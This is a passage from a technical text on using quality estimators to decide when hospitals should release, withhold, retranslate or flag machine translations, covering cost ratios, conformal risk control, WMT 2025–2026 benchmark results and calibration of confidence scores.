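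The curve also depends on who labels the translations. For *Data Troubles in Sentence Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Chelba, Zhou and colleagues had two groups judge the same output from a Google English–Spanish system. Native Spanish speakers with good English called 89% of the translations good, and professional translators 61%. By the first group's standard, an estimator could release about half of all translations with a selective risk of 5%, counting any imperfect translation as an error. By the professionals' standard, it could release only about 15%, even at a risk of 10%. For English–German, the native speakers accepted 98% of the translations, so by their standard the unfiltered output already exceeded a 95% target. A hospital that calibrates its system on lenient labels will therefore release far more translations than a professional translator would accept.

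### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system translates 1,000 sentences, and 20 of the translations contain a harmful error. The estimator catches 80% of the harmful translations and wrongly stops 10% of the others.

| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not harmful | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The system shows 88.6% of translations (its coverage), and the share of those with harmful errors (the selective risk) falls from 2% to 0.45%. It also interrupts users needlessly 98 times, about six times for every harmful error it catches.

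The total loss is 20C for releasing everything, 1,000W for withholding everything, and 4C + 114W for using the filter. The filter is better than releasing everything if 16C is more than 114W, so C/W must be above about 7. It is better than withholding everything if 4C is less than 886W, so C/W must be below about 221. The table gives the total losses in units of W.

| C/W | Release everything | Filter | Withhold everything |
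|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 134 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 314 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2,114 | 1,000 |

Both limits come from applying Chow's rule to groups of translations. About one in 7 of the withheld translations is harmful, so withholding that group is worthwhile if an error is more than 7 times as bad as an interruption. One in 221 of the released translations is harmful, so withholding those too would be better if an error is more than 221 times as bad.

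If withholding a translation means a ten-minute wait for an interpreter, the upper limit of 221 such waits comes to about 37 hours. Many medication errors are surely worse. For conversations that risk such errors, the hospital needs a stricter threshold, a better estimator or an interpreter from the start.

The limits also depend on the error rate. If only 2 of the 1,000 translations were harmful, the same estimator would stop about 101 translations to catch 1.6 harmful ones on average, and using it would be better than releasing everything only if the ratio were above about 63. The upper limit would rise to more than 2,000. A better translation system therefore makes the filter harder to justify in minor matters but allows translations to be released in more serious ones.

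That calculation assumes that the estimator works as well on the better system's output, which Marmonier and colleagues' findings make doubtful. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, found the same weakness when they tested how well several estimators separated translations with errors from those without. They used the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of good translations wrongly stopped. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On English–German, GEMBA-MQM reached 0.83 for a weak translation system but only 0.69 for GPT-4, probably because GPT-4's errors were subtler.

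The invented estimator would have an area under the curve of about 0.85, slightly better than any that Garland and Berger measured, so the example is not pessimistic. The comparison is rough because their data came from 2023 and they counted every error, however small.

Garland and Berger also explain how to find the best threshold from labelled data. A user needs the ROC curve, the proportion of translations with errors, and a figure for how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. In their example, one translation in six has an error, and missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is the point where the slope of the curve is ½. Beyond that point, the added false alarms do more harm than catching more errors prevents.

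The sample must come from the same translation system, language pair and kind of text as the hospital's conversations. Garland and Berger suggest about 50 translations with errors and 50 without as a rough minimum. If 2% of translations are harmful, experts would have to label about 2,500 translations for each language to find 50 harmful ones.

### Certifying a limit on harm

A hospital that can't estimate C can instead limit how often the system releases a harmful translation. A threshold chosen because it met this limit on past data may have done so by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adds a small correction to the observed rate to guarantee that the limit holds.

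Experts first label n translations as harmful or not, which gives the calibration set. For any threshold, let k be the number of calibration cases that are both released and harmful, and let α be the limit. The hospital may use the most lenient threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 cases and a limit of 2%, k can be at most 3, because 4/201 is 1.99% and 5/201 is 2.49%. The developer starts from a threshold that withholds everything, lowers it step by step, and stops before the threshold would release a fourth harmful translation.

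The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next patient's translation. Nobody has labelled it yet, so the formula counts it as the worst case, a harmful translation that the system releases. If the new case resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 201. When at most 4 of those 201 are both harmful and released, the chance that the new one is among them is at most 4/201.

If the calibration set is too small, the method withholds every translation. Even if k is 0, the condition requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most 2%, so n must be at least 49. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

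#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2% is a share of all translations, including the withheld ones. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this the generalized risk. A doctor reading a released translation wants to know the selective risk, which is the share of released translations that are harmful and can be much higher. If the system releases only a tenth of its translations, a generalized risk of 2% allows a fifth of the released ones to be harmful. In the constructed example, a 2% limit would also require almost no filtering, because releasing everything produces harm in 2% of cases.

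The same method can't simply limit selective risk instead. Its proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the measure being limited. This is true of the number of harmful translations released, but selective risk can go up. If 2 of 100 released translations are harmful and a stricter threshold withholds 20 sound ones, the risk rises from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail badly for such measures.

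Recent work relaxes the requirement, with tradeoffs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases the guarantee on stability, meaning how little any single case affects the choice of threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the choice to a fixed list of thresholds and adds a margin to the limit. A longer list requires more calibration cases.

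The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and the hospital has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The variation is larger with only 200 translations. If a threshold's true rate of translations that are both harmful and released is 3%, there is still about a 15% chance that the sample will contain three or fewer of them and the threshold will pass the 2% test.

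*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets the stricter goal of keeping selective risk below a target with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for the sample actually drawn. This takes more data. To be 95% sure that a threshold chosen in advance has a selective risk below 2%, a hospital would need at least 149 released translations, none of them harmful.

A limit on the average rate of harmful translations also doesn't protect each group of patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's translations are into Spanish and 10% into Pashto, and the system releases a harmful translation in 1% of the Spanish cases and 11% of the Pashto ones. The overall rate is 2%, so the system meets a 2% limit even though Pashto speakers face eleven times the risk that Spanish speakers do. The hospital could calibrate the system separately for each language, but it would need enough labelled cases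 in each.

#### When the new cases are different

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, in no particular order. A hospital breaks that assumption when it updates the translation app, starts using it in the emergency department, or admits patients who speak a new language. Users can break it too. If a doctor keeps rephrasing a withheld sentence until the system releases a translation, the system is translating sentences unlike those the experts labelled.

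Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for a known change in the mix of cases by weighting the calibration cases. If Vietnamese conversations become twice as common, the Vietnamese calibration cases can count for more. But no weighting helps with a language that is missing from the calibration set. Their general bound for other changes adds up the differences between the new case and each calibration case. With 200 calibration cases, a difference of 0.01 for each raises a 2% limit on harm to 202%, which rules nothing out. The actual increase in harm may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

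### Sending, retranslating or flagging

The system can withhold a doubtful translation, flag it, or send it to a human editor, and each option has its own drawbacks.

An editor charges for every sentence, takes time, and may still leave errors. In *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow*, Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues measured this trade-off on 966 English sentences from consumer complaints to a European public body. Professional translators edited all the machine translations into Dutch, and other professionals judged both versions acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers could then work out what would have happened if only translations below a given score had gone to an editor. The table's last column compares each row with the one above it.

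| Sent to an editor | Acceptable afterwards | Extra edits per extra acceptable translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | |
| 22.2% | 67.3% | 1.7 |
| 55.5% | 83.9% | 2.0 |
| 94.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 |
| All | 97.7% | 6.0 |

If an unacceptable sentence is as bad as 2.5 edits, the best choice in the table is to send 55.5% of the translations to an editor. If it is as bad as 100 edits, the office should send all of them, and the estimator is useless. The second ratio is closer to a hospital's, although these judges assessed whether a reader could understand the message, not whether an error could injure anyone. The judges still rejected 2.3% of the translations after editors had seen all of them.

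A cheaper option is to redo the translation with a stronger system. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes this among several uses of quality thresholds. In *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025), Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters to redo the lowest-scoring translations from a model with 7 billion. In human ratings of English–Spanish and English–Japanese translations, the combination matched the large model while using it for 30% to 50% of the texts. But the match was in average quality, and the large model's output can also contain harmful errors.

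Farinhas and colleagues also found it hard to set a fixed threshold, so they ranked a whole batch and passed a set share of it on. In a live conversation there is no batch to rank, because the system has to decide on each sentence as it comes.

Flagging seems to cost almost nothing, but its value depends entirely on what the reader does with the warning. Suppose readers reject a share q of flagged translations, and the share is the same for harmful and sound ones. The average cost of flagging is then

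(1 − q) × p × C + q × W

If readers reject flagged translations at the same rate whether they are harmful or sound, the expected loss from flagging is a weighted average of the expected losses from releasing and withholding the translation, so it can never be lower than the smaller of the two. Flagging can be the best choice only if readers reject harmful translations more often than sound ones. To do that, they need information that the estimator lacks, such as the patient's puzzled face or an answer that makes no sense.

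Professional editors have that information because they read both languages. Yet even for them, *QE4PE* (2025) found that highlighting likely errors had no significant effect on editing time, whether the highlights came from estimators or from an "oracle" representing ideal highlighting. The experiment excluded very poor translations, and editing time does not measure accuracy, so highlights may still help editors find errors.

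A doctor who can't read the translations would have to be very good at spotting harmful ones for flagging to be better than withholding. Suppose the system in the constructed example flagged its 114 doubtful translations instead of withholding them, with a cost ratio of 50. If doctors rejected a quarter of the 98 sound translations, they would have to reject at least 15 of the 16 harmful ones for flagging to be the better choice.

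## Benchmark evidence: agreement with human ratings

Any threshold depends on how well the estimator's scores separate sound translations from bad ones. Most of the public evidence on this comes from WMT's yearly competition. Translation systems from companies and universities translate the same texts, and human graders score the results. Developers of estimators receive the source texts and translations without the human scores, and submit their own scores. The organisers then measure how closely these agree with the human scores.

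### Ranking systems and ranking segments

At the system level, the organisers check whether an estimator and the graders agree on which of two translation systems is better overall, which helps a hospital choose an app. At the segment level, they check whether the two agree on which of two translations of the same passage is better. This is closer to deciding whether to withhold a particular sentence.

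Estimating the average quality of many segments is much easier than estimating the quality of one, because mistakes average out. Suppose an estimator typically misses the human grade by 15 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaged over 400 segments, the error shrinks to about 0.75 points, but for a doctor waiting for one translation, the estimate is still typically off by 15.

In 2025 the segment-level measure was pairwise accuracy with ties. For each source segment, the organisers compare the translations two at a time. Graders' scores rank the first translation as better than, worse than or equal to the second, and accuracy is the share of pairs that the estimator's scores rank the same way. An estimator that produces scores like 81.3 and 81.2 would almost never produce an exact tie, so the organisers treat small differences as ties, using the margin that gives that estimator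 its highest accuracy. For example, if graders give three translations 90, 90 and 40 and an estimator gives them 81, 79 and 60, the estimator ranks all three pairs correctly with a margin of 5, but only two without it.

Even this measure does not test a release decision, because a threshold has to work across different sentences. Suppose an estimator gives a flawless translation of a question about allergies 90 and a wrong one 80, and gives a flawless translation of directions to the toilet 50 and a wrong one 40. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but any threshold low enough to release the flawless directions also releases the wrong translation of the allergy question.

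### The 2025 results

The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, including English into Maasai and Bhojpuri. A program picked source texts it predicted would be hard to translate. The segments were whole paragraphs from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. About 20 translation systems took part in each language pair. Graders looked only at the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most.

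Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators, some of which also read a reference. Twelve of the 48 were general-purpose language models that the organisers gave a standard prompt. The table shows average results for some of the evaluators over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Evaluator | What it reads besides the output | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
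| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GEMBA-V2 | Source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Source | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi22 | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Claude 4 | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |

GPT-4.1 was the best of all 48 at ranking systems but did worse than many small trained models at ranking segments. A hospital that chose its estimator by system-level results would therefore get one that rates single passages poorly.

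The best segment-level results came from metrics that need a human reference translation. One of them, chrF, only counts the character sequences that an output shares with the reference, yet it beat every estimator that worked without a reference. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising because trained metrics had done better for years. They suggest that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed, but they do not establish the cause.

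An accuracy of 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve, which can be worked out from a control called Sentinel-src. It uses only the source, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and treats every pair as a tie. Its accuracy was 0.193, which means that graders gave equal scores in about 19% of pairs. Guessing by coin toss, with no ties, would be right on half of the remaining pairs, for an overall accuracy of about 0.40.

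By that standard, GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi22 were only 8 or 9 percentage points better than a coin flip, and MetricX-25-QE was 12 points better. Claude 4 was worse than a coin flip, probably because language models often give several translations the same round number, and the organisers' procedure can add ties but can't break them.

### The control that never sees the source

Sentinel-cand takes only the translation as input, so it can't check "I don't speak Spanish!" against the Italian source. Even so, its segment-level accuracy was 0.494, slightly higher than that of GPT-4.1 or CometKiwi22. It also scored higher than CometKiwi22 at ranking systems, 0.572 to 0.526.

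The control has learned what badly graded translations tend to look like. This works because graders mark down clumsy writing, and systems that produce it probably also get the meaning wrong more often. An estimator could therefore match CometKiwi22's result by scoring fluency alone. This doesn't prove that CometKiwi22 ignores the source, since it and the control may be right about different pairs. But a segment-level accuracy of 0.48 or 0.49 isn't evidence that an estimator detects errors in meaning. MetricX-25-QE agreed with the graders on only three more pairs per hundred than the control.

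The benchmark therefore heavily rewards detecting bad writing, which an English-speaking officer reading an English translation has some chance of noticing unaided. The officer needs help with mistranslations that read fluently, and an estimator could miss most of these and still rank near the middle of the benchmark.

Some translation systems reduce estimators' agreement with human ratings because their developers tuned them to get high scores from estimators. When Lavie and colleagues left out such systems and repeated the system-level comparison, agreement rose from 0.572 to 0.684 for the source-blind control and from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25-QE. It barely changed for GEMBA-V2, which prompts a general language model. A hospital should ask whether the developer of its translation app used the same estimator, or a closely related one, during training. If so, the app may have learned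 to produce errors that the estimator does not penalise.

### Finding errors and failing harder tests

A second task in 2025 asked estimators to mark the exact characters at fault and classify each error as major or minor. A mark in the right place with the wrong severity earned half credit. Lavie and colleagues report significant gaps between the estimators and human annotators, with large differences between languages. *Beyond Prompts* reports F1 scores of 27.3 and 35.5 out of 100 for two evaluators of this kind, GEMBA-ESA and ESA-AE.

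Averaging scores by segment can make a poor error detector look good. Suppose 70 of 100 segments contain no errors, and an estimator never marks anything. If each segment correctly left unmarked scores 100% and all segments count equally, the average is 70%, although the estimator has found no errors. The F1 scores in *Beyond Prompts* avoid this problem because they pool the errors from all segments. The pooled figure is the more useful one for a hospital.

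WMT also invites researchers to write "challenge sets", collections of cases meant to expose particular weaknesses. In 2025 these showed that estimators could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. They also revealed systematic gender bias in the estimators. For instance, the score changes with the grammatical gender of "the doctor" even though the source does not specify the doctor's gender. Scores were unstable for very poor or unusual outputs and agreed poorly with human grades for languages with little training data. One challenge set, by Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), covered empty translations and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages.

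Wrong-language output soon caused trouble outside such tests. To prepare for the 2026 competition, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) needed good translations of 3,277 documents to replace human references. They had seven models translate each document, mostly with several different prompts, and kept the version that ranked best under two estimators, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms because the program mistook Indonesian for Malay, leaving 145.

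Of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Of the 198 chosen for Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Most of the affected documents were transcripts of speech. A doctor who reads neither Kazakh nor Russian might not notice the substitution, because both can be written in Cyrillic letters. When Kanojia and colleagues subtracted points from any translation that the language program labelled as being in the wrong language, the number of wrong-language choices fell to zero. Any clinic that relies on an estimator could run a similar check, but it would penalize some correct translations because the program confuses Indonesian with Malay.

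### The 2026 results

WMT26 (2026) covered 21 language pairs. Graders switched to contrastive ESA, in which they see three translations of the same text at once. The references, previously translated from scratch by people, were now machine translations that a person had corrected or a program had selected.

The organisers also replaced the segment-level measure with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) had proposed. PDP reflects both which of two translations of the same source is better and by how much. If graders give them 90 and 40 and the estimator gives them 80 and 60, the differences are 50 and 20. PDP is the correlation between the graders' differences and the estimator's differences over all the pairs. Missing a wide gap lowers an estimator's score more than misjudging two nearly equal translations, which is sensible where some errors are much worse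 than others.

*Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the competition's findings paper for the eight language pairs that the organisers had given priority.

| Evaluator | Reads a reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10 | Yes | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
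| CometKiwi22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

General language models that were given no reference translation now led at both levels, and chrF had fallen well behind them. Tencent, which developed Hy-MT3, reports a PDP of 0.744 for its own evaluator, TransRubric. But that evaluator also runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its lead of 0.008 is too small to matter much.

The 2026 models are probably better than the 2025 models at judging single passages, but the two tables can't show by how much. A correlation of 0.736 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 0.489, and the grading method and the references changed in the same year. References made from machine translations may also have lowered chrF's results, since chrF depends entirely on references. CometKiwi22 did badly in both years, so a hospital would need a good reason to choose it over a current language model.

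A PDP of 0.736 also means that differences in the model's scores account for only about 54% of the variation in the corresponding differences in the graders' scores. Because PDP compares only translations of the same source, it does not show whether one threshold would work for both the allergy question and the directions to the toilet.

### Detecting error-free segments

The 2026 competition added a task closer to deciding whether to release a translation. The estimator had to label each translation true if it had no errors and false otherwise, without using a reference translation. WMT describes the goal as finding segments that people can publish or use without further human work.

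A segment counts as error-free if the grader gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. This definition is strict because errors include faults of style, register or local convention, as well as failures to follow an instruction that came with the text. It is also harder to meet because segments contain several sentences. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being flawless and the errors are independent, a five-sentence segment has only a 59% chance of being flawless.

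Entrants got no training data for the task. The organisers planned to compare their systems with three simple baselines: a threshold on a version of COMET that works without reference translations, scores from the data-filtering tool Bicleaner, and a program that labels every segment as faulty, which corresponds to a hospital withholding every translation.

#### How the task is scored

The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let a be the number of error-free translations released, b the faulty ones released, c the error-free ones withheld and d the faulty ones withheld. Then

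MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

MCC is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing. Plain accuracy would be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. In the constructed example of 1,000 translations, if "harmful" counts as "faulty", releasing everything is 98% accurate and using the filter is only 89.8% accurate. The filter's MCC is 0.31, while releasing everything gets 0 by convention, so MCC correctly favours the filter.

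The estimator with the higher MCC can still be the wrong one for a hospital. Suppose a second estimator catches 10 of the 20 harmful translations but withholds only 10 sound ones. The last row of the table gives the total loss if a harmful error is 50 times as bad as withholding a translation.

| | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful translations released | 4 | 10 |
| Sound translations withheld | 98 | 10 |
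| MCC | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Total loss | 314 | 520 |

The second estimator would win the competition, but the hospital should prefer the first if an error is more than about 16 times as bad as an interruption. A leaderboard for this task would be more useful to a hospital if it also showed the two kinds of mistake separately. The organisers planned to report precision and recall, which partly do this.

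#### Choosing a threshold in advance

Entrants in the score-prediction task could enter this task too by supplying a threshold, and WMT26 then treated every translation that passed the threshold as error-free. They had to choose it before seeing any grades made with the new method. A hospital that installs an estimator before labelling its own translations similarly has to choose a threshold without grades for those translations.

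Garland and Berger, who developed *Pterodactyl*, compared two example systems that separated good translations from bad ones about equally well. One had a slightly higher best MCC, but its score dropped quickly if the threshold was a little off. The other had a broad plateau, where small changes to the threshold made little difference. The developers designed *Pterodactyl* to have such a plateau, even though that means a lower best score. That seems right for a hospital too, since its patients and translation app will change after it sets the threshold.

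Neither developer speaks Northern Sámi, so they had to create artificial test data for it. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as error-free, and damaged the other half with random punctuation, missing or added words, and stray bits of the source text. They admit that this is nowhere near a real test set. Errors like these are much easier to detect than a fluent mistranslation.

The FACET system uses a simpler rule. It labels a segment error-free if none of its three passes leaves an error on the final list. This rule needs no numerical threshold, but its result depends on how readily the language model marks something as an error.

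The task also treats all errors alike, so a date in the wrong local format and a reversed dosage both make a segment "faulty". If an estimator could reliably identify error-free segments, a hospital could release those with some confidence. But the hospital would still have to decide what to do with the rest, many of which would contain only trivial faults.

### When the graders miss errors

All these results depend on the assumption that human grades are correct. That assumption was easier to defend when machine translations had many obvious mistakes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's grades with those from a stricter protocol, RATE, carried out by highly skilled professional translators. The RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's graders had marked, but WMT's graders had marked only 21% of the errors that RATE annotators found.

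Many of the extra errors were subtle, and some may not matter to patients. But the gap affects how good an estimator looks. xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM each covered more than 80% of the errors that WMT's graders had marked, but only between 33% and 44% of those that RATE found. An estimator that seems to catch most errors may therefore be catching most of the ones a hurried grader would notice. The "error-free" labels of 2026 come from a newer grading method, so the 21% does not apply to them directly. Still, the grader may have missed an error in a segment without marks.

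Graders also disagree with one another. The 2025 competition collected two independent grades for each translation in 14 of its language pairs, partly so that one set could serve as a human benchmark for the estimators. The second set arrived too late for the full analysis, and the main tables use only the first. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. With a cut-off of 85, the label of a fairly good translation will often depend on who graded it.

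Translation experts then revised the ten annotators' scores and averaged them to produce a standard. When choosing between two translations of the same text, the average annotator agreed with this standard 54.7% of the time and the best one 61.3%. TransRubric agreed 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, even though the standard came from the annotators' own scores. Its scores varied by 3.3 points over ten runs, much less than the annotators' scores did. This consistency makes it easier to set a threshold, but the scores can still be wrong in the same way each time.

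Low agreement among graders must account for part of the gap between 0.53 and 1.0 in the 2025 table, because no estimator can reach an accuracy of 1.0 against grades that another person would not reproduce. This is a reason to judge the estimators less harshly, but it doesn't make their scores any safer to act on.

#### Strong translations and weak references

Better translation systems also leave fewer errors for a benchmark to use. For *North Small Translate* (2026), annotators graded one strong system's output on the 2024 and 2026 test texts, though the graders and some details of the method differed between the two. In widely used languages, the system made so few errors on the 2024 texts that differences in xCOMET scores depended more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on real mistakes.

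Kanojia and colleagues found a similar problem in the translations that graders rated highest in 2025, a set of 1,409 paragraphs in seven language pairs with an average grade of 94.2. Within this set, the correlation with human grades was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET-XL and 0.07 for CometKiwi-XL. The three estimators had agreed closely with one another on a pool that also included broken translations, but mainly because all three could detect the broken ones.

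Trusting such scores can produce poor references, as some of those for 2026 show. For the final versions, Kanojia and colleagues relied mainly on MetricX-24, with the language check added. Human graders later rated some of these references level with the best competing systems, but where the procedure had passed over a leading commercial model's translation, the references were up to 17 points worse than the best systems. Judging systems against a reference worse than their own output can penalise them for correct translations.

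### From the benchmark to a hospital

A hospital can use these results to shortlist estimators, but not to set a threshold for withholding translations. To show why, the table gives the average human grade and average estimator scores for the translations of 2025 that people rated highest, in three language pairs. MetricX-24 predicts a penalty, so a lower score is better.

| Language pair | Human grade | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 penalty |
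|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 98.7 | 0.550 | 0.446 | 3.98 |
| English–Estonian | 88.9 | 0.697 | 0.564 | 8.26 |
| English–Icelandic | 83.4 | 0.647 | 0.520 | 7.57 |

A CometKiwi-XL threshold of 0.6 would be above the average score of the nearly perfect German translations but below that of the weaker Icelandic ones. MetricX-24 does give the German translations the best scores. Different people graded each language, so differences in leniency may explain part of the gap in grades. Even so, CometKiwi-XL's higher average for the weaker translations is another reason to calibrate each language separately.

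The languages and texts are also a poor match for a clinic. Neither year's official list includes Spanish or any translation into English, so the competition did not test the translation of a patient's answers for an English-speaking doctor. None of the test material was specifically medical or legal. The 2025 texts were deliberately hard, and graders saw only those on which systems disagreed, so the share of bad translations in the competition does not predict the share in a consultation. The segments were long written passages or transcripts, while a patient may reply with a few words whose meaning depends on the question.

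A hospital therefore still has to set its threshold on labelled translations from its own conversations.

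## Tests on serious errors: do low scores catch them?

Agreement with human graders does not show how an estimator scores the few translations that could injure someone, so researchers compare scores with errors directly. Some check whether translations given 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Others collect serious errors and count how many get low scores, and how many good translations do too.

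### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a researcher sorts translations into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that people judged correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (translations in the bin ÷ all translations) × gap

The table works this out for 1,000 translations, with invented numbers.

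| Stated confidence | Translations | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Below 0.7 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.041 |

The estimator's ECE is only 0.041, but in the top bin it implies a 3% risk of error when the true risk is 5%. If a hospital accepts only a 0.1% risk in a question about drug allergies, that gap of two percentage points is twenty times the hospital's limit.

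A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that an estimator can find errors. If 980 of 1,000 translations are harmless, an estimator that gives all 1,000 a score of 0.98 has an ECE of zero and catches none of the 20 harmful ones.

The measure also depends on someone's judgement of which translations are correct. Chelba and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to check how far the judges within each of their two groups agreed with one another. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.667. The professional translators reached 0.52 for English–German and only 0.17 for English–Spanish. A calibration table based on one professional's labels could therefore look quite different from one based on another's.

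### Asking a language model how sure it is

Anyone who translates with a chatbot can ask it how confident it is. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested such self-ratings with two open models from 2024, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. The translations were from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, and WMT's annotators had already marked the errors in them. The models rated each word of their own translations, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with a phrase from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompts did not identify the translator.

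The table gives Llama's average results over the five languages. F1 here runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | F1 for wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's probabilities | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Probability of the chosen word | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Stated phrase | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Stated number | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Random labels | | 0.06 |

Entropy had by far the best calibration, but it was worse at finding errors than the stated numbers, which had the worst calibration. None of the methods was good at finding errors. A detector that found half of the wrong words but raised nine false alarms for every correct alarm would also get an F1 of 0.17. The ranking differed between the two models. Stated phrases were the best method for Llama but, apart from random labels, the worst for Aya.

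The stated numbers were also coarse. Both models used only multiples of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya's answers were multiples of 0.2. The smallest nonzero risk such a model can output is 10%, so the number is useless to a hospital with a limit of 2%.

When the models rated whole words, they flagged punctuation too often and nouns and names too rarely. All the methods were also less accurate on grammatical words, a class that includes articles, prepositions and "not", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

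Marashian and colleagues found almost no correlation between what the models stated and the probabilities they computed, so using both might catch more errors than using either alone. Newer models may also judge their own words better, since they now lead at scoring whole passages.

### Putting a range around the score

An estimator can report a range instead of a single score. Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) did this in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* for COMET, which normally uses a reference translation as well as the source and the machine output. They ran COMET 100 times on each translation with dropout switched on and calculated a 95% interval from the spread of the scores.

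One example is the English sentence "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" The scores are in standard deviations from a grader's average.

| Meaning of the Russian translation | Human grade | Ordinary COMET | COMET with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's not willing to work" | −0.82 | 0.59 | 0.15 (−0.92 to 1.22) |
| "That will not work" | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.02 (0.67 to 1.37) |

Ordinary COMET rated the bad translation well above average. The new version still rated it slightly above average, but with a range wide enough to include the human grade.

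A range like this can supply the probability used in Chow's rule. Suppose a hospital treats any grade below −0.5 as unacceptable. If the possible grades follow a bell curve, as Glushkova and colleagues assume, the first translation has about a 12% chance of being unacceptable and the second has almost none. A system with a 2% limit on that chance would withhold the first translation despite its above-average score.

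After some adjustment on labelled data, the intervals had an ECE between 0.011 and 0.024 in nine language pairs. For intervals, ECE compares each confidence level with how often the intervals at that level contain the human grade. But an interval's width was a poor predictor of how wrong a score was. Its correlation with the size of the error ranged from 0.02 for English–Tamil to 0.28 for English–German. The correlation was higher with the more careful MQM grades, at 0.41 for English–German and 0.31 for Chinese–English.

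The ranges helped find bad translations. Glushkova and colleagues looked for the worst 2% of a set of English–German translations, using another system's output in place of a human reference. Ranking translations by their chance of a very low grade found more of the worst ones than ranking by score, except when the list for review was very short.

#### Do the ranges contain the true grade?

Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested several kinds of interval on 16 language pairs, again with an estimator that used a reference translation. The intervals were supposed to contain the human grade 90% of the time. Intervals from dropout contained it only 24% of the time, and those from five separately trained models 29%. Minimising the expected calibration error raised both figures to about 66%.

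Conformal prediction widens the intervals until they contain the true grade in a chosen share of labelled cases. It brought every method's coverage to about 90%, as expected in theory, but the dropout intervals had to become eight times as wide. Their average width was then 2.6 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, a range that wide centred on the average includes about 80% of them, so such an interval will often be too wide to show whether a translation should be released.

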